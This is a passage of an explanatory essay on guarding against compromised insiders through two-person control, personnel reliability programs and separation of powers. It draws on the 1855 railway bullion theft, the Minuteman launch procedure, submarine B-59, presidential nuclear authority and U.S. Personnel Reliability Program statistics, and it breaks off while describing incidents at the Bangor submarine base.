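# Two-person rules, personnel reliability programs and separation of powers against compromised insiders

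## Compromised insiders and the logic of dividing control

An insider is a person with authorized access to something an attacker wants to take, use or damage, such as a bank vault, a store of plutonium, a database or the powers of a head of government. Institutions use two-person rules, personnel reliability programs and the separation of powers to try to keep one insider from doing great harm alone. Most other security measures, such as guards, locks and passwords, are designed to keep out people who don't have permission to enter, so they don't keep out insiders.

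*Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, revised in 2020 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises states on protecting nuclear material, lists three things an insider may have that an outsider lacks: access, authority and knowledge. One of them can be enough. A manager at headquarters who hardly ever enters the plant may still have the authority to issue a false delivery order. Insiders also have time to pick the weakest target and the best day, set off an alarm to see who comes, or carry material out over months in amounts too small for the instruments to register. The IAEA counts staff of every rank as potential threats, along with vendors, contractors and visiting inspectors.

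In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) found that insiders had committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Hiring more guards also adds insiders. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts.

### Five routes to compromise

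A compromised insider serves someone else's harmful purpose, knowingly or not, because they have been bribed, coerced, deceived or persuaded, or because they believe in it. A hypothetical case illustrates how these differ. A laboratory technician knows the code to a freezer of dangerous virus samples, and a thief wants one vial.

- Bribery: the thief offers her two years' salary for the vial, and she accepts.
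- Coercion: he shows her photographs of her daughter walking to school and tells her what he wants.
- Conviction: she already believes in a cause that the thief's group serves, and she offers them the vial herself.
- Deception: she gets a message in her director's name, telling her to send a vial to a partner laboratory. The address is the thief's.
- Persuasion: an acquaintance spends months arguing that her employer is hiding a danger and that she ought to hand over a vial for an outside test. She knows the rule against it, and in the end she thinks she should break it.

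The methods are not sharply distinct, and a competent recruiter will mix them. A deceived technician thinks she is following the rules, while a persuaded one knows she is breaking a rule and approves of doing so. Conviction differs from persuasion in who convinced her and when.

The IAEA's list of motives runs to money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion, alone or combined. Money, ideology and coercion match three of the routes directly. Revenge and ego are more like openings, since a grievance or a vanity gives a recruiter something to work with. (Someone who acts purely out of revenge, with nobody behind him, serves no one else's purpose and so is not compromised in this sense. The same safeguards have to stop him anyway.)

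The route to compromise matters because personnel checks look for signs of guilt or weakness, and some routes leave none. A bribe-taker may have debts beforehand and unexplained money afterwards. A person of conviction has often talked to colleagues. Coercion can work on someone with a spotless record, and Bunn and Sagan point out that no amount of vetting or monitoring will stop people from protecting their families. The deceived technician has no motive, secret contact or bad conscience to detect. She could pass every test of character, even a lie detector, on the afternoon she posts the vial, because she believes she is doing her job.

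She does not know the message is fraudulent, so she hides nothing, and a colleague could uncover the fraud in a minute by telephoning the director's office. But she will also vouch for the message in good faith, and her colleague has every reason to believe her.

Official definitions were slow to cover people like the persuaded technician, who intends to break a rule but means no harm. The IAEA's 2008 guide defined an insider as a kind of adversary, meaning someone malicious. Bunn and Sagan objected that people with no plausible wish to do harm had caused serious incidents through terrible judgment, and that a security service looking only for malice would miss them. The 2020 guide has a broader definition and a separate category, the "unwitting insider", whom an adversary exploits without the insider's awareness. The technician still fits awkwardly, because an unwitting insider does not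 intend to break the rule and an "insider adversary" intends harm.

### What each safeguard assumes about people

The oldest way to divide control is to require people to act together. Two-person control is a rule or device under which an act needs two authorized people, each able to notice a wrong step by the other. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, puts the concept most simply as a requirement that nobody can get at the asset alone. A closely related method is what the IAEA calls compartmentalization, in which managers divide up areas, duties, working hours and information so that no single insider has enough of them to complete a harmful act.

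Both arrangements accept that anyone might go wrong but assume that two people will seldom do so together. They also assume that the second person is paying attention, understands the work and is willing to object. The IAEA therefore wants both members of a pair to have the training to recognize an incorrect step, and it warns that long friendship makes them complacent. The great advantage of joint action is that a partner can notice a wrong step without knowing whether an honest mistake, a bribe or a forged order led to it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), since replaced, gave the aim as keeping anyone who is alone with a nuclear weapon from making a mistake on it or doing something the procedures do not allow.

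Screening and observation, by contrast, start with the person. Under a personnel reliability program, people in sensitive posts are screened and continually observed, and those judged unreliable are removed. The program for American nuclear forces is known as the PRP. An insider-threat program is an organization's system for collecting and acting on signs that an insider may do harm. These methods depend on unreliability showing before the damage does, in a criminal record, debts, drinking or talk, and on somebody noticing and reporting it. Bunn and Sagan doubt that managers should rely heavily on this. Background checks often miss existing problems, and many insiders who later turned to crime were trustworthy when their employers checked them.

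Screening also leads to a regress, because somebody has to vet the people who do the vetting. Pedersen quotes the old Latin question of who will guard the guardians and observes that it can be asked without end. Requiring two people to act together at least shortens the chain, because they guard each other.

Separation of powers is the division of state authority among bodies that can block or remove one another's officers. It applies to people whom security offices cannot vet, because voters or legislatures choose them, and whose orders those offices may have to obey. Its designers did not rely on officeholders having good character. Pedersen traces the principle behind two-person control to the same source as the American constitution, and cites James Madison's line of 1788 that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Unlike a partner at a vault, who is a colleague with no stake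 in the outcome, a legislator or judge is supposed to be a rival who loses something when the president takes too much power. The arrangement therefore depends on a guess that officeholders will gain more by defending their own institution than by pleasing the leader who threatens it.

All three kinds of safeguard consist partly of rules that people must follow and partly of devices that enforce them. Pedersen calls these "human" and "engineered" implementation. The IAEA calls them administrative and technical measures, and classes the two-person rule as administrative. American missile silos have both. *Two-man rule*, an entry on the nuclear command website The President and the Bomb, describes both a regulation that requires two people and two launch keys that are too far apart for one person to turn within the short interval allowed.

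Whether a device or a person enforces divided control makes a large difference in practice. People bend rules to meet a deadline or to spare a friend trouble, and Bunn and Sagan count this among the most common failings of security-minded organizations. A two-key lock requires both keys every time, but it can't detect whether two people decided separately or one lent the other his key. Constitutions have few such devices, so when a court orders a president to stop, someone else has to decide to obey the court.

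### The arithmetic of two people

Suppose an attacker who approaches an insider has a probability *p* of compromising that person. If the insider can do the damage alone, the attacker succeeds with probability *p*. If the act needs two insiders, and the attacker's chance with each is separate from his chance with the other, he succeeds with probability

*p* × *p* = *p*²

If *p* is 5 percent (a figure chosen only for illustration), *p*² is 0.25 percent, so the chance falls from one in 20 to one in 400. Adding a third person under the same rule would lower it to one in 8,000.

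Adding a second insider reduces the risk only if the vault requires both people, and increases it if either can open the vault alone. Suppose each has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised. If the attacker needs only one of them, his chance is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75 percent. That is 39 times the 0.25 percent chance he has when the vault requires both. However, requiring both also lets either person block a legitimate act by refusing, falling ill or losing a key.

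The calculation also holds only if an honest partner always stops a dishonest one. If an honest partner misses one wrong step in ten, the act goes through in a tenth of the cases where exactly one of the two is compromised. The chance of such a case is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent, so these misses add 0.95 percentage points to the original 0.25 percent, for a total of 1.2 percent. Nearly four-fifths of that risk comes from honest partners failing to notice a wrong step.

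Before he wrote the guide with Matthew Bunn, Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards may make nuclear plants less secure, because several guards can fail through one shared fault (common-mode error), each may leave the work to the others (social shirking), and people who feel safer take bigger risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of the three effects. Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's argument is a reason to think carefully about numbers, but does not show that extra guards bring no substantial benefit. Bunn's view seems right for two-person control as well. On the figures above, a partner who misses one wrong step in ten still cuts the risk from 5 percent to 1.2 percent, which is worthwhile,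 though the remaining risk is well above *p*². A partner who misses half of the wrong steps leaves the risk at 5 percent, the same as for one insider working alone.

The larger assumption is independence, meaning that one person being compromised does not make it more likely that another is. The chance that both people are compromised is the chance that the first is, multiplied by the chance that the second is *given that the first is*. That second number stays at 5 percent only if the two are independent. If it were 50 percent, the joint risk would be 2.5 percent, and adding the second person would halve the risk rather than reduce it by the factor of twenty that the simple calculation gives.

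The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder took up the two-key idea in a classic 1975 paper. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes their claim that once different people or organizations hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the protected information. This is true of a breach of trust by one keyholder, but a single deception can be enough if it reaches both keyholders, such as a forged order sent to each of them.

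Collusion and common causes can both destroy the independence of safeguards. Collusion is knowing cooperation between insiders to defeat a safeguard, though the IAEA also uses the word for cooperation with an outsider. A common cause is a single event, message or false display that makes several safeguards fail together, even if the people involved do not know each other or suspect anything. The two problems need different remedies. Rotating partners makes it harder for two friends to plan a theft, but it does not protect against a forged order that both partners believe.

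Security professionals have tended to discount collusion. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, in which most respondents called a single malicious insider a highly credible threat and none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies of insiders made up roughly 10 percent of the crimes in one database they consulted. That share shows that the risk of collusion should not be treated as zero, but it does not measure how often two-person control fails, because it leaves out pairs who were never tempted or who stopped each other. The IAEA acknowledges that planners have trouble testing for collusion, because there are so many possible combinations of insiders with different access, authority and knowledge, and suggests that they evaluate the measures that hinder it instead. Estimating how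 far real pairs of people depart from independence requires evidence from robberies, spy cases, experiments and constitutional crises.

An attacker who needs two people also has to reveal himself twice. The risk this adds depends on the reporting rate, which is the share of people who refuse an improper approach and then report it to someone who can act. An insider who refuses and tells no one protects one key, but the attacker can still try the next person.

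## Two-person control, from bank vaults to nuclear weapons

By the 1850s English railways were carrying gold in safes with two locks, but a theft in 1855 showed that two locks do not guarantee two-person control. The South-Eastern Railway sent bullion by train from London to Folkestone and then by ship to Boulogne, in iron safes with locks made by Chubb. On the night of 15 May, thieves riding in the guard's van took about £12,000 in gold from three sealed boxes and replaced it with lead shot.

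*The Bullion Robbery on the South–Eastern Railway* (Willmore, 2025) transcribes The Times's report of the trial, where the prosecution explained how the gang got the keys. Edward Agar was a professional thief, and William Pierce was a ticket printer the railway had dismissed. Their two insiders were William Tester, a clerk in the traffic superintendent's office, and James Burgess, a guard who had worked for the railway for 13 years.

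The gang got the first key through Tester. Someone had lost a key on one of the boats, so the company sent the locks back to Chubb for alteration, and Tester handled the letters. When the new keys arrived, he slipped out with them and Agar took an impression in wax. Tester had brought two copies of the same key, so the gang still needed the other. To find it, Agar sent himself £200 in gold by rail under a false name, collected it at the Folkestone office and watched the clerk take the safe key from a cupboard. Later, he and Pierce waited until the clerks had gone out to meet a train. Pierce walked in, found the cupboard key still in its door, brought the safe key out for Agar to press into wax, and put it back.

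The copied keys did not fit at first, and Agar rode down the line with Burgess several times to try them. Preparing for two locks took the gang about a year. On the night of the robbery, though, staff had fastened only one, which an employee later said was usual.

Officials at Boulogne found one box 40 pounds lighter than it had been in London and the other two slightly heavier. The weights in Paris matched those at Boulogne, so investigators knew the theft had happened before Boulogne, but not who had done it. The gang kept silent until Agar was in prison for passing a forged cheque and Pierce kept the money meant for Agar's former partner, Fanny Kay. According to the British Transport Police, Kay was destitute by the summer of 1856 and went to the governor of Newgate prison. Police arrested the other three men that November.

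Pedersen blames the failure on poor administration, since the locks held. He also treats the safes as an early case of two-person control, which is less certain. According to the oldest account he found, from 1859, the agent in London, the agent in Folkestone and the ship's captain each had both keys. If so, any of them could have opened a safe alone, and the arrangement only kept the keys off the train. Either way, the gang needed a clerk with brief access to one key, an empty office and a guard who would look away, rather than the cooperation of two keyholders.

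American bankers took up the problem because of legal liability. In September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association reported on the law of safe-deposit companies, which rent out locked boxes inside a guarded vault. If a customer claimed that something was missing from his box, the company would want to show that its staff could not have taken it. Pedersen quotes the committee's complaint that attendants were often taking out and replacing boxes, "handling both keys", sometimes with the customer out of sight. The committee blamed overly courteous attendants and lazy customers.

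It advised companies never to keep a customer's key after renting out a box, and to put each box back while the customer watched. It also recommended that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed the vault, and that someone other than the employee who wound the time lock confirm the hour. By 1914, in an inheritance tax dispute with Illinois, the National Safe Deposit Company was telling the courts that only the customer and the company acting together could open a box.

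A customer is a good second keyholder for a safe deposit box because he owns the contents, but even he will hand over his key to avoid walking to the vault.

### No-lone zones and coded locks

In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the U.S. Air Force, studied the risk that an accident or a disturbed individual might set off a nuclear weapon. Their proposals included coded locks and a rule requiring at least two people to arm a weapon. The armed services and the weapons laboratories developed both ideas over the following years.

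The two-person requirement creates areas where nobody may be alone, which the military calls no-lone zones. Under the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, it applies wherever there is a nuclear explosive or one of its principal components. Both people must have technical knowledge of the work and be positioned where they can detect an incorrect or unauthorized operation. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) also requires that each person be able to detect such an operation promptly and that both be certified under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which screens and monitors people in nuclear posts.

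These conditions exclude many pairs that look adequate on a duty roster. A guard who watches a technician work on a warhead may not know which connection is wrong. A second technician in the next room would know, but he can't see the work, and if he notices the error in the log that evening, he may be hours too late. Even two competent people can share a false assumption, as airmen at Minot did in 2007 when they flew live nuclear warheads across the country by mistake.

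*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, ranks the two-person rule as the most important part of procedural security. But the second person's job is only to check that a colleague does what the procedure allows, not to judge whether the work is a good idea.

Two-person control also offers little protection if both people agree to misuse a bomb, or if armed men take it from them. In December 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

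These locks are called permissive action links. The Department of Defense defines one as a device, in or attached to a weapon system, that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. Higher command withholds the code from the people who have the weapon until it wants them to use it, so two soldiers who colluded would still lack the code.

Independence between two controls has been easier to achieve in hardware than with people. The Department of Defense describes two switches, called stronglinks, that isolate a modern warhead's firing circuit until each receives its own complicated pattern of pulses. A person has to enter one pattern, and sensors that detect the path of a real flight often supply the other. Because the patterns differ, a flaw that defeats one switch should leave the other working. A launch crew lacks this independence because its two officers have similar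 training, sit in the same room and read the same message.

### Launching a Minuteman missile

Minuteman missiles stand in underground silos on the northern Great Plains. Five launch centers, miles apart, share control of each squadron of 50 missiles, and two officers staff each center. Much of what is public about their work comes from former crew members, above all Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s who later studied nuclear command at Princeton. Bloomberg drew on Blair for a step-by-step account in January 2017. Together with other public accounts, it gives roughly this sequence:

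1. The president chooses a war plan, after consulting advisers if he wishes. A senior officer in the Pentagon's command center reads him a challenge code, and he proves who he is by reading the matching reply from a card he carries.
2. The command center sends the crews an encoded order of about 150 characters. It specifies the plan and the launch time, and includes codes for authenticating the order and unlocking the missiles.
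3. Both officers in a launch center copy down and decode the message.
4. They open a steel safe with two locks, for which each officer knows only one combination. It contains the launch keys and sealed authentication codes.
5. The officers compare the sealed codes with those in the message. A match tells them that the order is genuine.
6. They enter the unlock code and the details of the plan.
7. At the launch time they turn their two widely separated keys together.

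The sequence could take about five minutes from the president's decision. The Department of Defense confirms that missile crews cannot launch without a code from outside.

When a crew turns its keys, it casts only one vote to launch. An immediate launch takes votes from two centers, so an unauthorized one would need at least four officers as well as the unlock code. According to accounts of the Cold War system, a single vote starts a timer, and the launch goes ahead when the timer runs out unless another center cancels it. This is meant to let a single surviving crew launch after an attack has destroyed the others.

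If each officer again has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised, each center has a 0.25 percent chance that both of its officers are compromised. The chance of this happening at two or more of the five centers is about 0.006 percent, or one in 16,000. This estimate doesn't account for the code or for honest crews who might cancel the launch.

With a genuine order the same design makes refusal ineffective. If each crew refuses independently with probability *r*, and two votes are enough, the launch fails only when at least four of the five crews refuse:

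*r*⁵ + 5*r*⁴(1 − *r*)

If each crew has a 10 percent chance of refusing (*r* = 10 percent), the launch fails about once in 2,200 attempts. Even at 50 percent, it would succeed about 81 percent of the time. These figures leave out the timer and the power to cancel. People who work with nuclear weapons speak of an "always/never" rule: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. Dividing control among five centers serves both requirements.

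Blair also made the best-known allegation against the system. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had set the Minuteman unlock codes to zeros. He recalled that the launch checklist required crews to make sure nobody had dialed in any digit other than zero. He said the practice ended in 1977.

Foreign Policy reported in 2014 that the Air Force had denied Blair's claim about the code, telling the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The denial leaves open what code the crews used instead and how many people knew it. Blair had served on a missile crew, but he was describing the work some thirty years later. His claim is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

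The motive he gave is plausible. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes a "usability paradox" in which nuclear weapons must be ready enough to convince an enemy, but not so ready that one person's act or a mechanical fault could set one off. A commander who feared that the codes would never arrive in wartime would see the lock as a danger. If Blair was right, two keys, two padlocks and a second center still constrained the crews, but the protection of the outside code had disappeared for all crews at once.

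A missile submarine has no second launch center whose crew must also vote to launch. According to Bloomberg, the captain, the executive officer and two others authenticate the order, which includes the combination of a safe holding a key needed to fire. The missiles are ready after about 15 minutes, and many other crew members must take part. For most of the Cold War, American submarines had no lock that depended on an outside code, because planners feared that an enemy might destroy the transmitters before the code could be sent. The Navy added one in the 1990s, and the Department of Defense now lists submarine crews among those who need a transmitted code. Before the Navy added the lock, the main obstacle to a rogue captain was the rest of his crew, who spent months at sea under his command and so were poorly placed to judge his orders independently.

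### An authentic order from one person

All these steps test whether an order is authentic, and the safeguards are designed to let an authentic order through. The military standard that the Air Force follows prohibits deliberate launch except when a competent authority directs it. The Department of Defense names the president as the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons.

Presidential control over the use of nuclear weapons goes back to August 1945, when Harry Truman barred further atomic bombing of Japan without his express permission. Dwight Eisenhower later gave some commanders advance authority to fire in an emergency if they could not reach him. No law has required presidents to share this power with an equal. The office of Rep. Scott Peters notes in *HR 3564 "Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025"* that a president needs no agreement from Congress or senior military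 leaders.

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in 2021 that the president is "the sole nuclear launch authority" but does not launch the weapons alone. The Council for a Livable World, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, quotes only the first part of that statement. Both parts are accurate, because many people must act before a missile leaves its silo, but none of them has a formal right to withhold consent from a valid order.

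Major Harold Hering raised this gap in 1973, while training as a Minuteman launch officer, when he asked how he could tell that a launch order came from a sane president. According to the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who recovered the story, the Air Force took Hering off the course and a board recommended his discharge for failing to show the qualities of leadership. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. Hering replied that he did, because he had a conscience and an oath to keep.

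Hering asked whether there was a check anywhere in the launch procedure, and there was none. The Air Force had a serious argument against putting one in the capsule. Two lieutenants there can't see the intelligence the president has seen, and if each crew held its own inquiry, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would ever fly. That argument doesn't rule out a check elsewhere in the procedure.

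A year later, as Watergate was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger may have tried to improvise a check on the president's nuclear orders. In August 1974 he reportedly told military commanders to confirm any nuclear order from the White House with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying it out. The New York Times reported that month that Schlesinger had kept a close watch for orders that bypassed the normal chain of command. The claim that he gave an instruction about nuclear orders rests on later recollection, and no written instruction is publicly known. He also had no clear authority to give one. A commander who received an authentic order from Nixon would have had minutes to choose between the president and the secretary.

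The usual answer today is that officers must refuse an unlawful order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in November 2017 that he would have declined to proceed with an order he thought illegal. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. Officers do have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but it doesn't cover orders that are lawful but foolish. It also depends on one officer making a legal judgment very quickly, and a president could try to replace an officer who refused.

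Members of Congress have proposed requiring a second approval for a first nuclear strike. According to the legislation tracker Legis1, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025 would deny federal funds for such a strike unless Congress had expressly authorized it in a declaration of war. The Council for a Livable World lists a 2023 version by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, so the idea had already been introduced in Congress without becoming law.

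The rival bill would require the secretary of defense to certify that a first-strike order was valid and legal, Peters explains in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*. According to Congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, the requirement would not apply if Congress had declared war, if someone had already made a nuclear attack on the United States or a listed ally, or if American systems detected an incoming missile. Peters concedes that some critics will find this last exception too broad, while others will say that the bill restricts a president too much in a crisis.

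The choice between the two bills is largely between independence and speed. Congress does not owe its position to the president, but it may take days to assemble and vote. The defense secretary can be reached quickly by telephone, but is unlikely to judge a crisis independently of the president, who picks him and can dismiss him. The exception for incoming missiles adds another weakness, because a single false alarm could both mislead the president and suspend the need for a second opinion. In November 1979, for example, a training scenario on a computer at the North American air defense command made a large Soviet attack appear on live warning screens.

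In a 2023 poll cited by The Republic of Agora (2025), majorities wanted both Congress and military leaders to have more say in a decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The submarine B-59

The most famous case of a colleague stopping a nuclear launch comes from the Soviet navy. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers cornered the diesel submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were nearly flat, and men were fainting from the heat.

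In the popular version of the story, firing the torpedo required the consent of three officers. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused and prevented a nuclear war.

The evidence is thinner than this account suggests, and comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published Orlov's recollections in 2002, forty years after the event. Orlov remembered Savitsky losing his temper, shouting that war might already have begun and ordering his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. He said the captain then regained his composure, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov described a consultation rather than a vote, and did not say that the other two were divided. At least one fellow submarine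 commander doubted that Savitsky had given such an order.

In his own 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced. He described American aircraft flying low over the submarine, blinding the men on the bridge with searchlights and firing their guns close by, so that a captain could easily have believed he was under attack. Arkhipov did not claim to have cast a deciding vote.

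It is also unclear whether the torpedo formally needed a third officer's consent. Under standing orders, only Moscow could authorize its use, but surviving officers gave conflicting accounts of what their superiors told them before they sailed. Arkhipov's presence very probably helped, since he was a respected officer of the same rank as Savitsky and had reason to speak up. It is much less certain that a rule gave him a veto. He was on B-59 only because he was the brigade's chief of staff and had to travel on one of its boats.

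## Screening people for reliability since 1962

The outcome on B-59 may have depended more on which officer was aboard than on a rule. The United States began screening people for nuclear duty in 1962, four years after an American airman had a breakdown at RAF Sculthorpe, a base in eastern England that the U.S. Air Force used.

Around midday on 30 October 1958, a sergeant carrying a pistol shut himself inside one of Sculthorpe's buildings and threatened suicide. The air minister, George Ward, described the incident to the British Parliament the following week, in a statement recorded in Hansard as *Incident Sculthorpe*. The sergeant surrendered after about eight hours and went to hospital, and nobody was hurt. Ward assured members that no one could set off a nuclear explosion alone. He also thought it impossible for one person to get into a building that held the weapons.

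Four years later American officials gave a more alarming version. According to Realtime1960s' *Defense Department Orders Precautions*, a retelling of the news of 28 November 1962, they confirmed that the sergeant was a nuclear weapons maintenance technician who had threatened to fire at a bomb. They said that his supervisors had talked him out of it, and that a bullet could at most have set off the TNT. Ward had not mentioned a bomb, and it remains unclear how close the man was to one. If the American version is right, though, Ward's reassurance to Parliament about intruders did not address the risk from a technician whose job gave him access to the building.

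The Air Force introduced screening in 1962, and that November the Defense Department ordered it for all the services. By 1965 they shared one Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The Sculthorpe incident contributed to this, but the Air Force was already interested in screening. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, describes a panel of psychologists, psychiatrists and accident specialists that the Air Force had engaged in 1957 and 1958. The panel concluded that good screening might make an unauthorized launch less likely, but that no system could safeguard every act involving nuclear weapons.

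### From candidate to certified technician

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended in 2022) sets the current rules for two classes of job. "Critical" posts are for people who have both access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to misuse it, such as missile crews, and for people who control launch codes. "Controlled" posts are for people who have access but no such knowledge, such as crane operators, and for many of the armed guards. Cooks and clerks on the same base need no certification. An earlier directive, the department's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993), defined technical knowledge as knowing enough to tamper with a weapon in a way that normal monitoring could miss.

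An Air Force sergeant chosen to maintain warheads, which is a critical post, normally needs a Top Secret clearance based on an investigation that closed within the last five years. Medical staff review her health records and examine her only if the records are inadequate. A certifying official, usually her commander, reads her personnel file and any other information the base has about her conduct, and interviews her in person. She must also take drug tests and show that she can learn the work. If her job involved certain command-and-control codes, she would also face random polygraph tests.

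The certifying official looks for someone dependable, alert and emotionally stable, with sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The rules list nine groups of warning signs and, for each, circumstances that might excuse them. Debts a candidate can't pay, money they can't explain and secrets that would expose them to blackmail all count against them. The official has to reach what the Department of Defense calls "an overall common sense judgment", without a points system.

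He may grant an interim certification while an investigation is still under way, but two people with interim certifications may not work together as a two-person team. This is sensible, because otherwise neither member of the team would have been fully investigated.

After the sergeant is certified, her certifying official must observe her conduct often and consistently, including in her private life. *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014) quotes an Air Force colonel who explains that the standards apply on and off duty. She must report anything that might affect her own reliability, such as a new medication or a family crisis, and anything similar she notices in certified colleagues, who have the same duty towards her. A more senior "reviewing official" screens the certifying official.

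When doubts arise, the certifying official can suspend the sergeant for up to three months, and can extend this to a year. Suspected suicidal behavior requires suspension until a mental health assessment, and any alcohol-related incident requires at least a suspension. For decertification, which is more serious, the official must give her written reasons within 15 working days, and the removal goes on her permanent record if the reviewing official approves it. The officials must decertify her for some findings, including drug dealing, any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks, and the loss of her clearance. They must also do so if the certifying official loses confidence in her, which gives him wide discretion. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people who hold security clearances, the Army and Navy accept a written rebuttal, while the Air Force only lets her ask a higher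 authority to reconsider the final decision.

The Air Force had about 12,000 airmen in the program in 2012. Two years later it rewrote its manual to remove extra requirements that individual bases had added, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* reported. The Department of Defense now forbids such additions in all the services and makes the commander solely accountable for judging who is fit.

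### Continuous vetting

For decades the government investigated people before giving them a clearance and then again at long intervals, typically five years for Top Secret and ten for Secret. If someone's troubles began at a random point in a five-year cycle, the next investigation would be two and a half years away on average, though a supervisor might notice sooner.

Continuous vetting replaces periodic reinvestigations with automated checks of criminal, financial, terrorism and public records. An arrest or a bankruptcy produces an alert, and an analyst works out whether it concerns the right person and whether it matters. In October 2021 the Defense Department announced that it had enrolled all its clearance holders, more than three million people. The May 2022 version of the Personnel Reliability Program manual still called for a reinvestigation every five years.

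The new system alerts the security office to an arrest or a bad debt much sooner. It does little to detect conduct that leaves no official record, such as a new friendship or heavy drinking at home. The PRP still depends on colleagues and commanders to notice such conduct.

### Five thousand removals a year

Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, obtained the Defense Department's annual PRP statistics. They showed that an average of about 112,000 people a year held certification between 1975 and 1984, and that the services removed 51,199 over the decade, or more than 5,000 a year. A follow-up paper, *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991), extended the figures to 1990.

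| Year | Certified | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period, drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of removals and alcohol for 11 percent. Mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable accounted for 20 percent, and courts-martial and similar misconduct for 16 percent. Most of the rest were for poor attitude (15 percent) or negligence (8 percent).

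The certified force shrank because the services had fewer weapons and storage sites, and because alarms replaced some guards. Abrams attributed the falling removal rate mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military adopted in 1981. He found no evidence that commanders had simply become more lenient.

The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported Abrams's concern that if the services were removing 5,000 people a year, thousands with similar problems were probably still on duty. A Defense Department spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with the program. The department had a reasonable case, because any large group of young people will include some who start drinking too much or fall ill, and a program that never removed anyone would be more worrying than one that removed 5,000 a year. But everyone removed had passed the initial screening, and many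 had presumably worked with nuclear weapons while their problems developed.

In 1991 Abrams went further, arguing that the 1,900 removals in 1990 meant there were at least 1,900 unstable people in the nuclear forces at any one time. This doesn't follow, because 1,900 is the number removed over a year. The number on duty on a given day depends on how long each person had been unreliable before removal. If the average was six months, about 950 such people were on duty at any time, and if it was two years, about 3,800. These figures exclude anyone who was never caught. "Unstable" is also a harsh description of someone removed for lack of motivation.

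These corrections don't resolve his underlying worry, because the removal count doesn't measure how many unreliable people the program misses. The count rises when more people become unreliable, but also when supervisors get better at noticing them. Abrams knew of no independent evaluation that could separate these two causes.

Abrams found cases in which commanders knew about a problem and left people in place. In 1969 an Air Force major testified that he had kept three guards on nuclear security work because he was short of staff, although he knew they had dangerous psychiatric problems. An Army company commander ignored a subordinate's request for drug detection for three months, knowing that certified replacements would be hard to find. In another Army missile unit, 23 certified soldiers whom drug dealers had named as users stayed in the program because there was no hard evidence against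 them. A commander is well placed to observe his people, but removing someone leaves him with an empty post. Abrams wanted outside psychiatrists to do the monitoring and a physician to examine every candidate, but the present rules require neither.

### The Bangor killings

Four violent episodes then drew attention to the submarine base at Bangor, Washington, where about 1,000 of some 5,000 service members held PRP certification. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine guard shot himself in a watchtower after weeks of talking about suicide and claiming to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. In July a technician from the submarine Alaska, whose job was to help carry out orders to fire its missiles, suffocated an elderly couple in their home. In August police arrested a Navy commander, who had earlier served at Bangor, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death.

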